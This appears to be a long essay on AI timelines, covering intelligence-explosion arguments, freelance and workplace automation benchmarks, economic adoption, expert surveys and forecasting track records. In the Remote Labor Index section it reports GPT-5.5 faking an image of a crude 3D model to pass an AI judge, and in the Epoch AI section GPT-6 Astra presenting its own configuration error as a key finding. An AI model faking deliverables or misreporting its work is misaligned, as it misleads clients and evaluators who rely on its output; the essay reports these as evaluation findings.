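Suppose that every doubling in the quality of AI software also doubles the amount of AI research labour, but that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last because the easy ideas have already been found. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the last, because twice the labour is doing 1.5 times the work. If the first doubling took eight months, the second would take six and the third four and a half, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 32 months. In reality progress would hit some limit, but software could improve enormously first. If each doubling instead took 2.5 times as much research as the last, it would take 25% longer, and progress would slow down.

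A shortage of compute for experiments can turn the first case into the second. In Cotra's formula, twice the labour with the same compute multiplies the rate of progress by only √2, or about 1.41. The next doubling needs 1.5 times the research, so it takes 6% longer than the last. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, extra labour does not help at all.

In the November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil says he differs from forecasters who expect an explosion soon mostly over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI can keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

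METR's assessment does not refute Erdil, because AI could double the pace of research for a while before a shortage of experiments limits further gains, especially if Tadepalli is right about how much research compute contributed. But a doubling does count against the view that such bottlenecks already hold progress to its old rate. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

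Better software can also loosen the limit on compute. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and a system that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Sherburn therefore treats experimental taste as a multiplier on compute. If those savings grow as fast as AI labour, the fixed number of chips matters much less. But nobody has shown that they will continue for the many orders of magnitude that an explosion requires.

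If software cannot improve itself that far, progress still depends on more chips, power and data. Automating all work would also require machines that can do physical tasks and the many jobs with little training data. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is consistent for someone who takes these obstacles seriously.

The two sides used to disagree much more. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil recalls a November 2023 dialogue in which Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines, Cotra's were about three times as long as Kokotajlo's, and Erdil's were about three times as long as Cotra's. In a later interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI to take another three decades.

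In the podcast they agree that the remaining gap, between about 20% and somewhat more than 50%, is not very large. Both think either probability is high enough for society to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. Kokotajlo considers the full automation of AI research only slightly more likely than not in 2027, and says it could take until 2028 or 2029.

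Erdil also makes ambitious predictions. By 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Neither would show that AI can take over its own development. Stronger evidence for Kokotajlo's view would be algorithmic progress that keeps accelerating while the compute for experiments grows no faster than before.

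## Evidence from paid work and the economy

AI research may be an unusually easy place to use AI, because the staff know the models well and no outside client has to accept the result. To test models on other kinds of work, researchers have given them projects that people were paid to do and checked whether the results were good enough to use.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. One brief is for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, made from photographs. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

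An AI agent gets the brief and the files and works alone. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables they analysed, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

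| When | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about half that, at 21.3% and 20.8%.

Better test conditions explain some of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents later got up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the developers extended the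 time limit and added software. Fable 5 later scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, although it had a larger budget per project. Better models seem to account for much of the improvement.

The Center also tried using an AI judge instead of human evaluators. The AI judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people had passed it on 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model. Anyone who opened the model would have noticed that the picture didn't match, but an AI judge that cannot reliably operate the software may never open it.

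METR's time-horizon method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but this isn't true on the Remote Labor Index. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Even if AI could reliably complete month-long software tasks, it might still fail at some short jobs in other fields.

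### What a 41% automation rate is worth

A client who tries an AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails saves money, on average, only if

cost of an attempt < success rate × freelancer's price.

At a success rate of 41.3% and a price of $200, an attempt has to cost less than about $83 to be worthwhile, including the client's time for checking the result. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At the same success rate, an attempt that used the whole budget would be a poor bargain for a $200 job but a good one for a $2,000 job. Small changes in reliability or running cost can therefore decide whether a business has any reason to use a model.

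The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also excluded work that evaluators could not easily judge in a web viewer, which removed most back-end programming. Brand and Burnham point out that each project comes with a single, complete set of instructions, whereas office workers often have to find out what their employer wants. They expect a model with a very high score to change how people do these jobs, with more delegating and checking, without replacing the people.

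Scores depend as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of model. In February 2026, the top score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit language models better than animation does.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded each result against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and counted a task as safe to automate only if the model met all of them. In October, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

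Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, because models may be meeting the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A mistake like that makes a report misleading even if the rest of it is good.

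In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder to fix their mistakes through self-review.

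Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI expects a contractor to. That standard is lower than the one for employees, but it is still a standard for paid work.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make AI look unable to do the job. The scores are more informative than the pass rate. If the grading stayed the same between the two rounds, the best model's average shortfall fell from 35% to 18% in about three weeks.

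Epoch AI's Anson Ho had tried something similar in February in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and his predictions can be checked against later models. He gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to analyse data and write a publishable article about the results, and a 50% chance that it would by around late 2028 or early 2029. He gave only a 50% chance that by mid-2028 AI would be able to do the routine work of moving a finished article onto two websites.

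Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives a more favorable assessment using a narrower definition of AGI: an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI by this definition, but adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

### Adoption, revenue and profit

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

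Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Even a company that saved a little on customer service could report an effect. Total gains could still be rising, because the share would not change if companies that already reported an effect gained more. McKinsey and the Census evidently surveyed different kinds of company, since the share of McKinsey's respondents reporting an effect on profit is larger than the share of companies the Census finds using AI at all.

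The shortage of computing capacity in May suggests that demand at the AI companies themselves is much stronger. Their revenue is better evidence of present usefulness than their spending on data centres, because customers mostly pay for help they get now, whereas the spending reflects what investors expect later. But revenue depends on prices. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, so customers would have to buy 25% more tokens for Anthropic to earn the same amount. High revenue may also come from a few heavy users, such as programmers, so it doesn't show that AI can do most kinds of work.

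### AI as normal technology

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, offer the best-known explanation for the economy's slow response. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread slowly, as electricity did. They still expect it to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divides AI's spread through the economy into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users try the products, and finally organizations rebuild their work around them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. When factories first got electricity, their owners put an electric generator where the steam engine had been and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that they could send electric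 power wherever a machine needed it, and so could rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

Evidence about one stage is only weak evidence about the next. Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Programming, for instance, has three parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and then testing, delivering and maintaining it. Narayanan estimates that writing the code was only about a third of the work to begin with, and he thinks the other two parts are growing.

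All of this evidence concerns how fast AI spreads, and it could look the same even if AI already matched people at everything. Narayanan agrees, in one sense, that AGI has arrived. He believes today's models could transform the economy without further improvement, once businesses and regulators have spent a couple of decades adapting to them.

His claims about what AI can do are separate. He argues that models are much better at tasks with checkable answers than at creative work, and that humanlike AI is still a long way off, though he describes his explanations as hypotheses. In July he thought models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that lie behind great discoveries, apart from a few cases in narrow areas. The proof on the Navier–Stokes problem two months later makes those exceptions look more significant. But a computer can check a proof, so this success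 does not contradict his distinction. Narayanan also argues that some tasks, such as predicting the weather a year ahead, are impossible for any intelligence. That limits superintelligence but not AGI, which only has to match people.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. A model with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a business could safely hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so someone would have to check everything. Narayanan's group found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years of model releases, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Companies that hold back because models are unreliable are responding to a real weakness, so their caution is evidence about the models' ability as well as about adoption.

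### How much a slow economy counts against near AGI

Forecasters with short timelines can accept most of Narayanan's account of adoption. A system could pass the LEAP test before most employers had changed anything, because contracts, regulation and habit would delay the economic effects of even a perfect system.

Hong and colleagues add a reason to expect little warning. An employer who must find and fix the mistakes in every result gains only a little from a model that meets 80% of the requirements, but may gain much more from one that meets all of them. Models could therefore improve steadily for years while their economic effect stayed small.

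A rough calculation illustrates why today's economy is only weak evidence against AGI being near. Suppose someone thinks an economy like today's would be 80% likely if AGI were two years away and 95% likely if it were decades away. If they started by giving each possibility a 50% chance, they should now give the nearer one about 46%. Someone who thinks AI close to AGI would already have produced large profits should give the nearer date a lower probability than that.

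That second view has some merit, because the delay depends on what the technology can do. An AI that matched skilled professionals could read a company's files, join its meetings and help redesign its work, whereas electric motors could not rearrange a factory. Such an AI might need less adaptation from the company than any earlier technology did. But Narayanan doubts that AI agents will be drop-in replacements for workers, and the models Hong tested could not replace Epoch AI's staff. The comparison with electricity fits models like these better than it would fit a system that passed the LEAP test.

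Narayanan says his framework applies unless some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects look different. Even then, he does not expect everyone to lose their jobs quickly, partly because new medicines, for example, would still need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. But AI companies can use their own models without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt, so slow adoption elsewhere does not prevent the kind of acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

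### Economic evidence that could separate the two explanations

National productivity figures are a poor test of AI's ability, because they would stay low for a while whether AI lacked ability or businesses were slow to use it. The market for freelance work should respond sooner, because someone who needs a logo can switch to AI without reorganizing a company. If the Remote Labor Index measures what clients care about, prices or orders should fall first for the kinds of project that models now pass and stay steady for those they still fail.

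Another test is to track how businesses use a single model after its release. If adoption is the main obstacle, they should keep finding new uses for it for years, even though the model doesn't change. If ability is the main obstacle, use should level off soon and jump when a better model arrives. Researchers would have to allow for price cuts, and for customers who switch to the newer model simply because it is available.

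The division of labour inside software companies is also informative, because they face few of the delays that slow hospitals. Narayanan expects people to spend more of their time deciding what to build and evaluating the results. A fall in programming hours would fit both his view and the view that AGI is near. But if AGI is near, the time people spend on deciding and evaluating should start to shrink too, and companies should release more AI output that no employee has reviewed, without more failures than before.

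One good or bad product should not change anyone's view much. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes it as strange that interest in the normal-technology thesis surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. The same caution applies to the jump from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, although it continued a year of rising scores.

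## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

Many people rely on expert opinion until economic tests like these give a clear answer. AI researchers have already seen most of the evidence on scaling, benchmarks and automation, but their forecasts are an unreliable summary of it because the answers can change by decades with the wording of the question.

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results. It is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expected dates seem to have moved earlier again, as they had in the previous round.

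That earlier round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and put the median date for HLMI at 2047, compared with 2060 in the summer of 2022. According to Grace and colleagues, the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Almost all of the change since 2016 therefore came in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six venues in 2023 instead of two, but this does not explain the change, because those from the four new venues gave similar answers.

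Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 such tasks, including folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. Respondents moved 21 of them earlier and 11 later, for an average shift of one year. These dates had less room to move because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years. Even so, it is odd that the long-range forecast moved 13 years earlier while forecasts for the steps leading to it barely changed. This suggests that many researchers' long-range dates are tentative and can shift a lot after a year of striking news.

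### Who replies

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 15% of them took part. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to keep the sample representative by offering payment, sending reminders, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so too many replies from AI safety campaigners are unlikely to explain the results.

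Some groups replied less often. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person invited, though they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average, and they tended to expect HLMI sooner. If everyone had answered, the median date might have been slightly earlier.

Surveys of published authors miss some of the most relevant knowledge because it is now inside companies that do not publish it, and reminding more people to respond cannot fix this. For instance, the evidence METR found most informative at Anthropic is still secret. The respondents are also specialists in AI rather than in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, and AI Impacts advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates.

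### Four versions of one question

AI Impacts deliberately asks about human-level AI in several ways. It asks some people about machines that can do every task and others about machines that can do every occupation. Within each group, half the respondents name the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get a fixed number of years and give the chance that the milestone arrives within it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

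| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving said in 20 years. Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years put the chance at only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Respondents may have taken the numbers in the question as a hint about which answers were reasonable.

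The difference between tasks and occupations is larger still. For the same 20 years, the median chance was 30% for every task but only 2% for every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences in optimism between the two groups cannot explain the gap.

The questions were worded differently, which could have affected the answers. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about such a job will probably give a later date than people who have only read the words "every task".

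Some respondents may also have misread the question. The survey told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption", but Sarma and colleagues say the occupation milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. If reviewers of the forecasting literature can misread the question, respondents could too.

A third approach gives some support to the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. At a constant pace, an area that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years people gave when asked directly about HLMI and far from the 93 years for all occupations. But HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level, so the typical area's date is likely to be too early. The projection would be too late if progress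 is accelerating, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

### Turning the answers into one date

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This type of curve has two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly, but the combined forecast changed little.

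Grace and colleagues combined the curves by averaging the probabilities for each calendar year. Averaging the dates doesn't work because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for an even chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. When forecasts are averaged, a confident minority can raise the probabilities for early years, and a doubtful minority can lower them for later years. Adamczewski found that, throughout the survey, pooling by the median instead gave lower probabilities at first and higher ones later.

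The mean also changes little when a small probability is replaced by a tiny one. The average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and the average of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% and 1.0% for the same pairs. That method does not work here because many respondents' curves are practically at 0 or 1 in any given year, and a single such curve would determine the combined result.

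Adamczewski's version pools the task and occupation answers and uses medians. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore yield a median date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so 2073 does not replace the other dates. Most coverage of the survey has quoted only 2047, which hides how much the date depends on which answers are used and how they are combined.

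None of the three dates shows how much the respondents disagreed. In Adamczewski's version, the middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, and a quarter gave less than 1%. Grace and colleagues explain that the band around the average curve in their graph is narrow because the sample was large. The band measures uncertainty about the average opinion, not the spread of individual opinions.

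### The AAAI question about scaling

People who doubt that AGI is near often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current AI approaches would achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

The question is about a method and does not mention a year. A researcher who expects someone to reach AGI by 2032 by inventing a better learning method should answer "unlikely", and so should one who thinks AGI is impossible. A researcher who expects scaling alone to succeed in 2070 should answer "likely". The answers therefore do not show which respondents expect AGI sooner, and they cannot be used to calculate a median date.

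It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. When the AAAI published its results, reasoning models were about six months old. Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether it would be scaling or a new approach to train these models with far more reinforcement learning, or to run thousands of them as agents. "Unlikely" could also mean a 5% chance to one person and 40% to another.

The survey is good evidence that, in early 2025, most of these researchers did not think larger versions of existing systems would be enough to reach AGI. This counts against forecasts that assume only scale is needed. It counts less against the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because the project expects AI systems to help find whatever else is needed.

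### What the LEAP panel forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks for dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as an attempt to systematically map what computer scientists, economists and other specialists believe about AI, and why. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Its organizers put the same questions to members of the public for comparison.

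The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognize AGI before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

The experts' overall chances are therefore 0.8 times these figures:

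| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so linear interpolation gives a date halfway between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, and the median respondent may differ from one answer to another.

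A frequent criticism is that LEAP's panellists are forecasting when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, which may be well after a system first meets the test. A panellist who expects such a system in 2035 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040. Showing that an AI beats the best professionals in every desk occupation would take a lot of testing, and some panellists may refuse to call a machine AGI if they believe it understands nothing, whatever it can do. The panel could also agree too early, if an impressive product persuades them before anyone has tested it in the less familiar occupations.

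The organizers had a good reason to ask the question this way, since someone has to decide whether a forecast came true. Some academics and executives already say that AGI has arrived, and most of their colleagues disagree, so the date would otherwise depend on whom one asked. Agreement would probably come years after AGI itself. That delay could explain part of the gap between the panel and forecasters who expect AGI around 2030, but hardly two decades of it.

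### Researchers, superforecasters, markets and executives

LEAP is useful for comparing groups because it gives them the same questions. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, experts by 2030, and the public by 2037.

Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together. The institute asked both groups to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. The public's average hardly changed.

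Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, give earlier dates than the surveys. The price of a contract works as a rough probability. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that markets, like models based on growth in compute, gave central estimates in the 2030s. Part of the difference arises because market prices can change every day, while the 2047 date reflects what researchers thought in October 2023. People who choose to trade on AI probably also follow the subject more closely than others, and may be more excited by it.

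Markets are also a weak guide to distant dates because traders who think a long-dated price is wrong have little incentive to tie up their money in correcting it. A contract certain to pay $1 in 2050 is worth only about 39 cents today to someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere.

Company leaders such as Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman tend to be the most confident. They may have seen models that nobody outside their companies has used, but they also have a financial interest in the answer because they have chips or shares to sell. That interest does not make them wrong, and METR independently found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

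Academics have interests too. A researcher who has spent 20 years on an alternative to neural networks would like to believe that neural networks are about to fail. Lifland and colleagues sell no AI products, but they are known for a scenario called "AI 2027", and their new forecast matches that date. Judging each group by what it knows is safer than judging it by its interests. Researchers know why particular systems fail, while superforecasters are practised at turning vague evidence into probabilities. Neither group has had much feedback on forecasts that run for decades, because few such forecasts have reached their target dates.

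### Why the two sides do not persuade each other

In a study published in 2024, the institute that runs LEAP tested whether discussion would reduce disagreement on a related question, the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100. It brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all specialists, gave a median of 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither side moved far towards the other during the study, so having seen different evidence was probably not the only reason they disagreed.

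The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to close the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer about the long term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly the world can change. The same difference may well divide people over the date of AGI, though the study did not test that.

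The LEAP answers show how such a disagreement can survive new evidence. When the institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, the medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But the public expected the eight-hour milestone seven years later than the experts did and nine years later than the superforecasters did. If the year had ended with a horizon of 3.4 hours, every group could have said that events were going as it expected, and none would have had a reason to change its later dates.

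Forecasts differ most on what happens once AI can do AI research. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that AI would then make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median researcher thought it about as likely to be right as wrong. But the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 60% within 30 years. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to progress much faster than this from matching the best AI researchers to beating top experts in nearly every field. Someone who shares their view will treat a doubling of research speed at one company as the start of an intelligence explosion, while someone who expects the later stages to take decades can accept the same measurement and keep a median date in the 2040s.

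## How past predictions about AI have turned out

Nobody can check forecasts for the 2040s yet, but the dates of many shorter-term forecasts have passed. In the past two years, most forecasters underestimated AI progress, whereas the best-known early researchers greatly overestimated it.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. When they said something was six months away, it typically took six to 18 months.

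Several of the clearest misses were on questions that the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the experts' forecast for FrontierMath, and the other figures come from Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
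|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
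| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon forecast suggests that forecasters erred partly because they relied on an older, slower trend. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, so a forecast of 3.4 hours by December implied doubling about every seven months. That was METR's average since 2019, but the horizon had been growing much faster since 2024. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, by often forecasting a rate halfway between the two.

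Most forecasters were right about the wider economy. They expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

People who already expected rapid progress made better predictions about benchmark results. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

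| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is an expert's reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

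The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that this score already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. The overall median was right because other people responded after the announcement.

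Even these respondents, who were more optimistic about AI's abilities than almost anyone, expected only about half the revenue the companies earned. They also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was.

### The 2022 tournament

An older set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 making predictions and trying to persuade one another. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

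One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

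The tournament's 2030 questions are still open, but some of its other questions about AI have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares four outcomes with the probabilities participants gave them. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

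| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all four results at once, so the outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. Even if an Olympiad gold medal had guaranteed the other three, the implied chance would have been only 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters were badly wrong about language models, but their error was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

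Superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

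Their long-range answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median for the same event by 2100 was only 3%, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Forecasts this low probably reflect a general sense that something is unlikely, so the difference between 1% and 3% for AGI by 2030 may not mean much.

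### The surprise in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000). According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

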